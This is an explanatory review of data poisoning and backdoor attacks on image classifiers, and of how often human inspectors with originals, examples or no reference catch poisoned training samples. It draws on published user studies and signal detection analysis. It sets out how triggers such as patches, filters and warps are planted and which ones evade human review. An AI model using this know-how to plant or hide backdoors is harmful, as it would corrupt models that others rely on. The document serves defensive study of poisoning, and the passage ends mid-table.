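# Human inspection of training data for poisoning: what defenders with different knowledge can detect

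## What is data poisoning, and who is in a position to inspect for it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large collection of examples, called the training set, so anyone who can change the training set can influence the model's answers. A *poisoned sample* is a training example that someone has altered or added to change what the model learns.

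Attackers can poison training data because of how developers gather it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) notes that CLIP, an image model, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Many smaller projects buy data from vendors or scrape it from sites they do not control. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists several cases from outside the laboratory. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. In another, extremists uploaded pictures with false, antisemitic tags to corrupt Google's image search results.

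Cinà and colleagues also divide poisoning by its purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, targeted poisoning makes it fail on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that stays dormant until the attacker triggers it. A developer who tests a model before using it has a fair chance of noticing indiscriminate poisoning, because it lowers the test scores. A backdoor barely changes the scores, so detecting it seems to depend largely on whether somebody looks at the data.

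### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

The standard illustration is a traffic-sign classifier, which identifies the road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of American road signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They then added poisoned samples to the training set. Each was a photograph of a stop sign, mislabelled as "speed limit", with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign.

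Training leads a model to use whatever features predict the labels. In the ordinary photographs, the red octagon predicts "stop". In the poisoned ones, the label doesn't match the octagon, and only the yellow square distinguishes them from the ordinary photographs. The model can fit both groups by relying on the square whenever it appears. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that, in general, the content of a poisoned image contradicts its label, so the model comes to rely on the added pattern, which is easy to learn.

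The result is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular *trigger*. Here the trigger is the yellow square, and when it was present, the classifier of Gu and colleagues misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a text model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a style of writing.

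The sticker by itself does little harm. In a variant of the experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the network assign any sign with a yellow square to a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without stickers. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly.

Yet on ordinary photographs, the backdoored stop-sign model scored 89.3% and the clean one 90.0%. No sensible buyer would reject a model over a 0.7-point difference. A version whose trigger was a picture of a flower scored 90.2%, slightly better than the clean model.

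The reason is that test accuracy and the success of the attack depend on different inputs. Write x for a test photograph, y for its true class and f(x) for the model's answer. Write T(x) for the same photograph with the trigger on it, and t for the class the attacker wants. Then:

- accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines the *attack success rate* as the share of test samples from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class once they carry the trigger. An ordinary test set contains no triggered inputs T(x), so the model's behaviour on them cannot affect the accuracy figure. Even if one test photograph in a thousand happened to contain a yellow note, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

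Breaking the score down by class helps only a little. In the yellow-square model, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. But a buyer would need an otherwise identical, honestly trained model to recognise the drop, and a buyer who could train one would have less reason to buy the model.

The *poison ratio* is the share of the training set that is poisoned. In an easier version of the experiment, with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough for the attack to work. Later attacks need much less. Zeng and colleagues cite work in which 0.01% was enough for attacks that change both the picture and its label, and 0.05% for one that leaves the label alone. In a collection the size of the traffic-sign set, 10% is 861 photographs and 0.05% is about four. Those very low figures come from other datasets,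 and four photographs might well be too few to work in one this small, but they give an idea of how rare the poisoned examples an inspector has to find may be.

### What an inspector would see in the data

Terms vary between surveys, and the US government has its own taxonomy, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The most useful division for someone inspecting the data comes from Zeng and colleagues, who classify attacks by whether the attacker changed only the label, only the features, or both. Features are the content of the sample, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text.

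In a *label-only* attack, the photograph is genuine and only the label is wrong, as when a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". An inspector who looks at the pictures without their labels cannot notice the attack, since, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, flipping a label introduces no strange-looking artefacts. An inspector who checks each picture against its label can see the mismatch, but this is only weak evidence of an attack, because honest datasets contain wrong labels too. By one estimate, 6% of the labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the average across ten datasets is 3.3%. Someone cleaning the data should remove the sample either way, so the cause matters mainly to someone trying to decide whether an attack has taken place. Label-only attacks involve no trigger and mostly serve to make a model less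 accurate.

The stop sign with the yellow square is an example of a *label-feature* attack, which changes both the image and its label. An inspector could detect it from either the odd patch in the image or the label that does not fit. Turner and colleagues regarded this as the main weakness of the early backdoor attacks. They hid 100 such samples among 50,000 training images, used a simple program to rank the images by how badly their labels fitted, and looked through the top of the list by hand. Several poisoned images there were clearly mislabelled.

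*Feature-only* attacks leave no contradiction between image and label. The inspector sees a speed-limit sign labelled "speed limit", and the only thing wrong is some change in the picture. Such a sample is called a *clean-label poison* because its label still looks right to a person. Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if all its poisoned samples appear correctly labelled to a human, so their definition depends on a human observer and not on any property of the file. A recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), reaches the usual conclusion that attacks with wrong labels typically leave conspicuous mismatches between label and image, while clean-label attacks stay plausible to human annotators and are far harder to detect.

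An image with a clean label can still look visibly altered. For example, a speed-limit sign covered in coloured speckle looks wrong even when its label is correct. Goldblum and colleagues list "true clean-label attacks" as an open problem because existing methods often allow changes large enough to visibly corrupt the images. Researchers who have tested clean-label poisons on people disagree about how visible they are, partly because they chose different attacks and images.

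Some clean-label poisons are also hard to inspect for because the trigger does not appear in the training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe a text attack in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the words that later set off the backdoor. Even an inspector who knew the trigger and searched the whole dataset for it would find none of the poisoned sentences.

A visible trigger's form affects how odd it looks. Cinà and colleagues distinguish a patch, which replaces a small block of the picture, from a functional trigger, which spreads a change such as a faint overlay or a slight warp across the image. A semantic trigger is something that makes sense in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. The yellow square was added to the training photographs as a digital patch, but its real-world counterpart is a Post-it note. People do stick things on road signs, so a photograph of a stop sign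 with a note on it is unusual but possible. Whether an inspector should find it suspicious depends on what the other photographs available for comparison look like.

### Three defenders and two meanings of "stealthy"

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied that dependence in *Hide and Seek*. They reproduced 20 published attacks on image classifiers, half of them backdoor attacks and half evasion attacks, and asked people to judge the resulting images. Evasion attacks alter an image to fool an unpoisoned model after training, so the results describe attacked images in general, not only poisoned training samples. They defined three kinds of defender by how much each knows about the dataset.

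The *informed defender* can compare each suspect sample with its original. Liu and colleagues have in mind the owner of the original dataset, guarding against tampering. A road authority that took the 8,612 sign photographs itself, sent them to a contractor for processing and got them back would be in this position. But if an attacker adds a photograph that never had an original, the defender has nothing to compare it with, although the missing original is itself a warning. And when a developer has scraped the data from the web, there may be no trusted earlier copy.

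The *knowledgeable defender* has normal examples from the same dataset but not the originals of the suspect samples. For example, an engineer who has worked with road-sign photographs for a year knows how blurred they tend to be, how they are cropped and how often the signs have graffiti. Liu and colleagues gave their participants a much more limited version of this knowledge by showing them three clean images from the dataset.

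The *referenceless defender* has no normal examples to compare with, and represents a novice who downloads a finished model from a public collection and reuses it. The study still showed participants in this role pictures to judge. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a real downloader as having a small set of clean test images but none of the poisoned training data.

| Defender | Meant to be | Has, besides the suspect sample | Can ask |
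|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Owner of the original dataset | The sample's original | Is this identical to the original? |
| Knowledgeable | Someone familiar with the data | Normal examples from the same dataset | Does this look like the others? |
| Referenceless | Novice who reuses a public model | Nothing | Does this look normal? |

Because the questions differ, an attack must meet different conditions to escape each defender. The informed defender can detect any visible change, however natural the altered picture looks, so a stealthy attack must make a change the eye cannot see. Liu and colleagues call this *invisibility*. The knowledgeable and referenceless defenders do not know what the picture looked like before, so they can only judge whether it fits their idea of a normal picture. For them, an attack is stealthy if its samples have *visual benignness*, meaning that they look like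 ordinary images, however large the alteration.

An image can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose someone puts a warm photographic filter over a picture of a stop sign. The colour shift is obvious beside the original, but someone who sees only the filtered picture could think it was taken at sunset. One attack in the study used this sort of filter, and participants nearly always noticed the change when they had the original to compare and mostly accepted the image when they didn't. Conversely, an unpoisoned photograph that is blurred and badly cropped may look suspicious to someone with no reference, while the owner can see that it matches the original exactly.

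Much of the literature on attacks measures stealth by how far the altered image lies from the original. This measures invisibility, which matters to an owner who can compare the two images, but much less to anyone without the original. Liu and colleagues checked 24 such measures of similarity and quality against human judgements. Eleven correlated strongly with how often people noticed a change when they saw the altered image beside the original, but none did when people saw it without the original.

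Their questions were also about pictures, not labels, which in the traffic-sign example are half of what an inspector of training data would normally have. A referenceless defender who would accept the stickered sign as an ordinary photograph might still question its "speed limit" label. A defender with the original labels could find the change by comparing the labels, without looking at the sign.

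### Knowing the data and knowing the attack

The three defenders are ranked by their knowledge of the data, but inspectors also differ, separately, in how much they know about the attack. A dataset's owner may never have heard of backdoors, while a security researcher may know every published trigger but not what the photographs in a particular collection normally look like. Zeng and colleagues write that, in practice, the defender usually does not know which mechanism the attacker used.

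Defenders can have different levels of knowledge about an attack. *GREAT* (2025), a study of poisoned text, defines some of these levels for auditors that are language models working from written instructions. One auditor has only its general knowledge of existing backdoors. Another, the "distribution-aware" auditor, has information about the kind of trigger to expect, such as angry language, but not its wording or structure. In the road-sign example, an inspector might first be warned only that someone may have tampered with the set, then be given a hint to look for stickers, and finally be told that the trigger is a yellow square at the foot of a stop sign. At that point, the inspector can simply search for the square and no longer has to judge what is normal.

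Human experiments suggest that explaining an attack to people helps them detect it, but only to a limited extent. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, explained to 40 people how each attack worked, then had them sort traffic-sign images into clean and altered. The participants missed 8.7% of the signs with a patch on them and 38.6% of the signs with a slight warp, which could pass for a camera effect. They also wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean signs mixed in with the warped ones.

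In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had three clean examples for reference missed about 82% of images altered by the same warping method. Liu and colleagues do not mention giving them a lesson like the one Nguyen and Tran gave. Knowledge of the attack is a natural explanation for the large gap between the two results, but it cannot be the only one, because the studies used different pictures. Liu and colleagues drew theirs from six datasets, only one of which consisted of traffic signs.

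A general warning about poisoning may not help inspectors when the changes are too faint to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), annotators saw groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, and had to pick out the poisoned one, with 200 groups for each of three datasets. They knew that there might be backdoor patterns and that one image in every five was poisoned, which is far more than a real inspector would know. They still did no better than chance, which in this test means picking the wrong image 80% of the time.

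The two kinds of knowledge can partly substitute for each other. An owner with the originals needs to know very little about attacks, because any unexplained difference from them deserves attention, whatever its purpose. A description of the trigger should help the knowledgeable and referenceless defenders much more, because they can use it to decide which of the many oddities in a real dataset matter. No experiment described here varied both kinds of knowledge at once, so this remains an inference. A detection rate measured in people who had just had the attack explained to them is likely to be too high an estimate for people who had not.

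### Detection, misses and false alarms

Suppose an inspector looks at ten photographs of road signs, four poisoned and six clean. The inspector flags three of the poisoned photographs as suspicious, along with a clean one that shows a sign with a harmless scratch.

- The *detection rate* is the share of poisoned samples that the inspector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The *miss rate* is the share of poisoned samples that the inspector passes as clean: 1 of 4, or 25%. It is always one minus the detection rate.
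- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean samples that the inspector flags: 1 of 6, or about 17%.

The detection and miss rates are divided by the number of poisoned samples, and the false-alarm rate by the number of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues use the same formulas but call the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Liu and colleagues count judgements instead of samples, so a picture seen by twenty people counts as twenty judgements. They also include evasion attacks. Nguyen and Tran use "fooling rates" for both the miss rate on altered images and the false-alarm rate on clean ones.

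A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged. An inspector who flags every picture detects all of the poison but also flags every clean picture. One who flags a tenth of the pictures at random will, on average, flag a tenth of the poisoned ones and a tenth of the clean ones. Guessing gives equal detection and false-alarm rates on average, so inspectors are telling poisoned pictures from clean ones only to the extent that their detection rate exceeds their false-alarm rate.

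The share of flagged samples that are really poisoned depends on the poison ratio as well as on these rates. The ten photographs were 40% poisoned, far more than a real attack would need. If the same inspector checked 1,000 photographs at a poison ratio of 10%, with unchanged rates, they would flag 75 of the 100 poisoned photographs and 150 of the 900 clean ones. A larger share of the flags would be mistakes, two-thirds in this case, because the poison is rarer. The 775 photographs that passed would still contain 25 poisoned ones, or about 3%.

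These detection rates measure how well a person spotted poison in the training data. The attack success rate is measured separately, on the finished classifier. An inspector can find most of the poisoned examples and still miss enough for the backdoor to work.

### The assumption that a person would notice

Both defenders and attackers have tended to treat human visual inspection as the barrier to poisoning. In the abstract of their survey, Goldblum and colleagues attribute the weakness of modern datasets to "the absence of trustworthy human supervision over the data collection process". Zeng and colleagues take this to imply that supervision would have prevented the attacks, and they describe human inspection as traditionally the "final backstop" against poisoning. Their reading goes somewhat further than the survey. Goldblum and colleagues say that a person who inspected mislabelled poisons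 would probably detect them, and they present clean-label attacks as the attackers' way to avoid this detection.

People who design attacks also assume that someone may inspect the data. Turner and colleagues studied label-consistent poisons because they thought it quite likely that somebody would inspect the suspicious samples. According to Liu and colleagues, much of the attack literature is based on the assumption that inexperienced users may be unable to examine a model's code or parameters, but that even a novice can look at pictures and spot an anomaly. Attacks therefore have to be stealthy, and their designers usually say that they are, but Liu and colleagues found that the designers had seldom tested this on people.

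The assumption still underlies advice in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey. The survey recommends software that ranks suspicious samples so that people can inspect the worst first, which presupposes that they will recognise a poisoned sample when they see one. A testable version of the assumption is that a person who looks through training data without being told what to look for will flag nearly all the poisoned samples and few of the clean ones, whether or not they have the originals for comparison.

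## How often do people spot altered images with the original, with examples, or with nothing?

The most direct evidence comes from the user study in *Hide and Seek*. When Liu and colleagues showed people altered images next to the originals, the viewers noticed 75.9% of the alterations, so they missed about a quarter even with the original on the screen. People who saw three clean examples from the same dataset flagged 62.2% of the altered images, and people who had nothing to compare with flagged 67.9%. Those with no reference did better on this measure than those with examples, although the researchers had expected them to do worst.

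### How the study worked

Only half of the 20 attacks in the study are backdoor attacks. Liu and colleagues tested these in 13 versions, because three of them have two variants each. The rest are evasion attacks, whose images someone inspecting training data would never see. Some of the backdoor images aren't training samples either. TrojanNet, for example, adds a small network to a finished model, so its trigger appears only when somebody uses the backdoor.

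The researchers ran every attack on six image datasets. ImageNet has fairly large everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures of things like cats and trucks, and GTSRB has German traffic signs. The other three contain digits: house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), computer-generated digits (SYNDIGIT), and handwritten digits combined with patches of colour photographs (MNIST-M).

In the questionnaires, the informed defenders saw 20 pairs of images, each an original and a second version, and said whether the two looked identical. The two were identical in 10% of the pairs. The knowledgeable defenders saw three clean images, then marked each of 20 more from the same dataset as benign or suspicious. The referenceless defenders did the same task without the three clean images. To fit all the images into the same space, the researchers shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels,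 enlarged the small images fourfold and put a white border around them.

Over six weeks, senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements. Of these questionnaires, 504 came with originals, 512 with examples and 510 with neither. Liu and colleagues chose these students because they resemble the system administrators who might do such work. Some of the students already knew about attacks on machine learning. All three questionnaires went to the same kind of student, so the "novices" and the "dataset owners" differed in what they saw, not in skill. The study can therefore show the effect of lacking a reference, but not of lacking training.

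The students took a median of 91 seconds for the 20 pairs and 66 seconds for the 20 single images with examples, or about 4.6 and 3.3 seconds per item. More time might not have helped much. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated how real each photograph looked. An evasion attack had altered half of the photographs, and the participants were not shown the originals. They took 6.8 seconds per image on average, and the faster ones tended to do better, though perhaps only because people who find a task easy also finish it sooner.

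The students also flagged some clean images as altered, with a false-alarm rate of 5.23% when they had the original, 12.46% with three examples and 23.70% with nothing. A false alarm with the original means calling two identical pictures different, so the 5.23% mostly reflects carelessness. Liu and colleagues compare it with the share of wrong labels in standard datasets. The rates were higher in the other two conditions because students also flagged clean images that looked odd.

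### Patches, noise and whole-image changes

Detection rates varied widely between attacks. When people saw the original beside the altered image, they noticed a square patch most often, 98.9% of the time, and the faint noise of one evasion attack least often, 23.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues sorted the attacks into local patches, noise that changes many pixels very slightly, and transformations of the whole image, such as a colour filter.

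| Type of change | With the original | With three examples | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patches (5 backdoor versions) | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| Noise from backdoor attacks (3 versions) | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Noise from evasion attacks (9 attacks) | 62.0% | 49.4% | up to 61% |
| Whole-image transformations (5 backdoor versions, 1 evasion attack) | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
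| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |

The study does not report a single average for backdoors, but these group averages allow an estimate. If each of the 13 backdoor versions counts equally, people flagged about 80% of backdoor images when they saw the original and somewhere around 70% when they didn't. The overall averages are lower because they include the evasion attacks, which people spotted less often.

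The assumption that a person would notice is nearly true for *local patches*. People flagged the square patch 98.9% of the time with the original, 99.1% with examples and 98.6% with nothing. They needed no reference because a block of unrelated pixels clashes with the rest of the picture. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people also caught most of the patched traffic signs and wrongly flagged only 6.1% of the clean ones. But the patches in these experiments were digital additions, such as a black-and-white square in the corner. Neither study tested how often people flag something that could really be there, like the yellow Post-it note on the stop sign, and they could well flag it less often.

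*Noise* looks like film grain or coloured speckle. People flagged it considerably more often in backdoor attacks than in evasion attacks. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that backdoor noise has to be distinctive enough for a model to learn, which tends to make it visible to people too, while evasion noise only has to change how an existing model classifies one picture.

Two of the attacks in the study use clean-label poisons, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people detect such poisons readily, with or without a reference. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, published three years later, still takes the opposite view and cites HiddenTrigger as one example. Liu and colleagues had shown people HiddenTrigger's poisoned training images, and it belongs to the group of noise backdoors that people flagged 70% to 80% of the time. On this attack, the user study deserves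 more weight than the survey because it measured how often people spot the poisoned images, while the survey assumes they are hard to spot.

Newer clean-label poisons may be harder to spot. The attacks in the study date from 2021 or earlier, and annotators did no better than chance against the 2026 attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. No single detection rate therefore applies to all clean-label poisons.

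*Whole-image transformations* gave the most varied results. One backdoor attack, which applies an Instagram colour filter to the picture, shows most clearly how much detection can depend on having the original. People noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they had the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it.

Yet some participants who called the filtered pictures benign may have noticed the filter. The questionnaire asked whether an image was benign or suspicious, and a student who recognises an Instagram filter has little reason to call it suspicious. Fazlija and colleagues instead told participants that filters and unnatural colours count as modifications, then had them rate single photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). One of their six attacks, which shifts the colours of the whole picture, was also among the 20 in *Hide and Seek*. Its images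 scored −1.06 on average, compared with +0.92 for unaltered photographs in the same test. Participants rated altered images as less real than unaltered ones for all six attacks, although for the subtlest attack the averages were only −0.52 for altered images and +0.59 for unaltered ones.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Fazlija and colleagues tested only evasion attacks, against an unusually robust model that may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. Still, their results suggest that an inspector who knows to recheck any filtered image would do better than the students who accepted most of the Instagram images.

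Slight warping was hard to see in every condition. People flagged 28.5% of warped images when they had the original, 17.8% when they had three examples and 32.6% when they had neither. People with examples could hardly tell warped images from clean ones, since they also flagged 12.46% of the clean ones, a difference of only five percentage points. People with nothing did slightly better, with a difference of nine points. The original helped far more. People who had it flagged only 5.23% of identical pairs, a difference of 23 points.

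But some changes that cover the whole picture are easy to spot. Nguyen and Tran, who devised the warping method, also tested three older attacks that add something across the entire image. Their participants missed 38.6% of the warped signs, but only 1.4% of those with a second picture blended in, 2.7% of those with faint stripes and 2.3% of those with an artificial reflection. They attribute this to people being good at spotting something that does not belong in a picture but bad at recognising a small distortion of what is already there.

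### Image size and background

The same alteration can be obvious in one dataset and nearly invisible in another. In the questionnaire that included clean examples, Liu and colleagues compared three of their datasets, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SYNDIGIT.

Small patches were harder to spot in the larger ImageNet pictures, where they cover a smaller share of the image. A four-by-four-pixel square covers about 1.6% of a 32-by-32 picture but only 0.03% of a 224-by-224 one. Blended images and warping were also harder to see in the larger pictures. Noise was harder to see in ImageNet because its photographs are full of detail. Liu and colleagues remark that noise stands out against a blue sky or a white wall. Foliage or a crowd would presumably hide much of it. In SYNDIGIT, where each picture shows a digit on a simple background, people flagged most kinds of alteration at a high rate.

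These comparisons are less precise than the overall averages because the 10,209 judgements from the questionnaire with examples are spread over 23 attack versions and six datasets, an average of at most about 74 per combination. Differences of a few percentage points between datasets could easily be chance. The general pattern is more reliable because it appears across several attacks.

The dataset also had a large effect on false alarms. MNIST-M images look odd even when unaltered, because the digits are set on scraps of photographs. People with three examples flagged 30.3% of the clean images, compared with 48.8% for people without examples. On ImageNet, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions. People already know roughly what a photograph of a dog should look like, so three examples add little. Examples are most useful when the data are strange, because they show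 inspectors which oddities are normal.

The ImageNet results are probably the best guide for someone inspecting ordinary photographs from the web. They suggest that such an inspector would raise few false alarms but would miss small patches and faint noise more often than the averages imply.

### Why similarity scores work only with the original

The mean squared error is a simple example of the similarity scores that attack designers use as a measure of stealth. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, x′ᵢ its brightness in the altered version, and n the number of pixel values, then

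mean squared error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The formula compares a picture only with its original, as an informed defender does by eye, and nothing in it represents what pictures normally look like. Three of the attacks in the study illustrate the difference:

| Alteration | Mean squared error | Flagged with the original | Flagged without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warp | 46 | 28.5% | 17.8–32.6% |
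| Square patch | 948 | 98.9% | 98.6–99.1% |
| Instagram filter | 4,225 | 98.6% | 33–39% |

By this measure, the filter changes the picture more than four times as much as the patch does. When people had the original, they noticed both changes almost every time. Without it, they still flagged nearly every patched picture but missed most of the filtered ones.

Liu and colleagues ranked all the attacks by each score and by detection rate, then measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no relationship. For mean squared error, the correlation was 0.79 when people saw the original, 0.55 when they saw examples and 0.42 when they saw neither. LPIPS, which compares pictures using features that a neural network has learned, held up best without any reference, but its correlation still fell from 0.78 to 0.59.

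For noise attacks, however, the best scores still correlated at 0.84 with detection by people who had examples and at 0.80 with detection by people who had neither examples nor the original. This makes sense because speckle looks wrong on its own. Adding more of it takes the picture further from the original and also makes it look less like a photograph, whereas a colour filter can do the first without the second.

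Fazlija and colleagues found even weaker agreement when they compared 15 such scores with human ratings of individual pictures, one attack at a time. This is a harder test than ranking whole attacks against each other, because pictures altered by the same attack differ less. The best score reached a correlation of 0.46 for one of the six attacks, but it seldom exceeded 0.3 for the others and was about zero for some.

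### Are people without a reference really better inspectors?

In a study by Liu and colleagues, people with no reference flagged 67.9% of altered images, and people with examples flagged 62.2%. Liu and colleagues write that these results refute some researchers' claim that altered images are likely to escape novices who do not know the dataset. They also note that people seem to flag more aggressively without a reference, which is why false alarms rose as well. This weakens the refutation, since people who flag more of everything catch more altered images without any gain in skill.

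Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates skill from readiness to flag. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that each thing a person looks at produces an amount of evidence that is partly random. Here, the evidence is how suspicious a picture looks. Altered pictures look more suspicious on average than clean ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves with different centres. The inspector flags every picture above a chosen level of suspicion, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more altered pictures but also produces more false alarms. It does not improve the inspector's skill, which depends on how far apart the two curves are.

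*Sensitivity (d′)* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The calculation uses a function z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas, as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives them, are:

- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
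- c = −½ [ z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

A d′ of 0 means that the inspector is guessing. The number c describes the criterion, and a positive c means that the inspector is reluctant to flag. For people with three examples, z(62.2%) is 0.31 and z(12.46%) is −1.15, so d′ is 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46, and c is half of 1.15 − 0.31, or 0.42. The same calculation for each group gives:

| Defender | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
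|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.33 | 0.46 |
| Knowledgeable | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Referenceless | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.18 | 0.13 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell altered images from clean ones, falls at each step as people have less to compare with. Reluctance to flag changes most between knowledgeable defenders and those without a reference, dropping from 0.42 to 0.13. People without a reference caught more altered images because they flagged more images, although their sensitivity was somewhat lower.

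If people with examples had wrongly flagged 23.7% of clean pictures, as people without a reference did, their d′ of 1.46 implies that they would have caught about 77% of the altered ones instead of 62.2%. If people without a reference had wrongly flagged only 12.46% of clean pictures, as people with examples did, they would have caught about 51% of the altered ones.

Another comparison does not rely on bell curves. If the people with examples had also flagged a random 13% of the pictures they passed, their false-alarm rate would have risen to 23.7% and their detection rate to 67.1%. That detection rate is less than a percentage point below that of people without a reference, so random flagging could account for nearly all of their apparent advantage.

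If 1% of 10,000 pictures were poisoned and these rates applied, inspectors with examples would flag 62 poisoned pictures and about 1,230 clean ones. Inspectors without examples would flag 68 poisoned pictures and about 2,350 clean ones. They would catch six more poisoned pictures but raise about 1,100 more false alarms, and someone would have to check or discard each of those clean pictures.

The d′ values are rough. They come from pooled judgements, and pooling ignores differences between people and between items, as *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* notes about its own worked example. The items here range from a nearly invisible warp to an obvious square, so a d′ of 1.46 does not describe any particular attack. The study also gives the proportion of clean pictures only for the questionnaire with originals. If the clean pictures in the other two questionnaires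 came from the six datasets in different proportions, the false-alarm rates would differ for that reason alone, because MNIST-M pictures look so odd.

The d′ of 2.3 for informed defenders comes from the formula above, which is for yes-or-no judgements about one thing at a time, but these defenders judged whether two pictures were the same. Researchers often use a differencing model for same-or-different tasks, as in *Change deafness for real spatialized environmental scenes*, a study of whether listeners notice changes in sounds. That model gives a d′ of about 3.7 for the informed defenders. They did much better than the others under either model, but the size of their lead depends on which one is used.

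The results for knowledgeable and referenceless defenders are closer, and a known bias in d′ could affect the comparison. The formula assumes that altered pictures vary as much in suspiciousness as clean ones do. When they vary more, d′ comes out too high, particularly for people who are reluctant to flag. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* found that, across 11 visual detection datasets, d′ was on average 36% higher than a measure that uses response times to correct for this. Knowledgeable defenders, who had examples, were more reluctant to flag than referenceless ones, so their d′ is probably more inflated. However, the order of the two groups would reverse only if altered pictures varied nearly three times as much as clean ones, which would be a large difference, though not impossible with such a mixture of attacks.

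On this evidence, three clean examples probably made people slightly better inspectors and certainly made them more cautious. Liu and colleagues are right that people without a reference were no more likely to accept altered pictures. But this does not show that a downloader who knows nothing about a dataset can inspect it as well as somebody who works with it, especially since seeing three pictures teaches a person much less than a year of experience.

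The same method helps explain the gap between the two tests of warped images. Nguyen and Tran's participants were better at telling warped images from unaltered ones, with a d′ of about 1.2 for warped signs, compared with about 0.2 for the students with examples. Hearing about the attack may also have made them readier to call any image altered, but that alone doesn't explain why they caught more.

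### Inspectors who do not really look

All these figures come from people who made an effort. Liu and colleagues first planned to run the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested the version of the questionnaire that showed the originals there, collecting 200 submissions at $0.50 each, and accepted only workers whose previous employers had approved more than 95% of their work. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones, which anyone who looked would get right.

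The workers said that about 50% of the identical pairs and about 50% of the completely different pairs were different, which is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues linked this to reports of fraudulent workers and automated programs on the site, and stopped using it because of the cost and the poor data.

Without the check pairs, a 50% detection rate on altered images would have looked like a mediocre result, not far below the students' rate, even though d′ was about zero. A company that pays strangers to inspect its training data could be misled in the same way, and workers' approval ratings do not protect against this.

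Better screening of participants seems to help. Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online through Prolific and required them to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then hid six attention checks among the 100 photographs participants rated. Some checks were blatantly distorted pictures, and others were pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two of these checks. The remaining participants distinguished altered from real photographs in all six experiments.

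## How often do professional annotators catch poisoned images in a labelled dataset?

Zeng and colleagues showed 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies images with their labels, which is what someone checking real training data usually sees. The students in Liu and colleagues' study saw only the images. The annotators caught about nine in ten poisoned images when the label was wrong, but fewer than one in seven when the label was right and the attacker had altered only the picture.

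### How the test worked

The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and were only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers made 16 datasets of 1,000 pictures each and poisoned 10% of the pictures in every dataset, using a different attack for each one. They put the poisoned pictures in the same 100 positions every time to make the results comparable. Three annotators inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one, because seeing one attack might change how a person approached the next dataset.

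The annotators saw each picture with its label on a web page and had to decide whether the picture was clean and whether it matched the label. They had no originals to compare against, but nine-tenths of the pictures were normal, so they became familiar with hundreds of ordinary examples. This puts them closest to the knowledgeable defender, though they also had the label as a clue.

One dataset contained label-only poisons, in which the researchers replaced the correct label with a random wrong one. Ten contained label-feature poisons, including patches, blended pictures, reflections and slight warps. The other five contained feature-only poisons, which are clean-label by definition.

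| What the attacker changed | Datasets | Annotators | Poison caught | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
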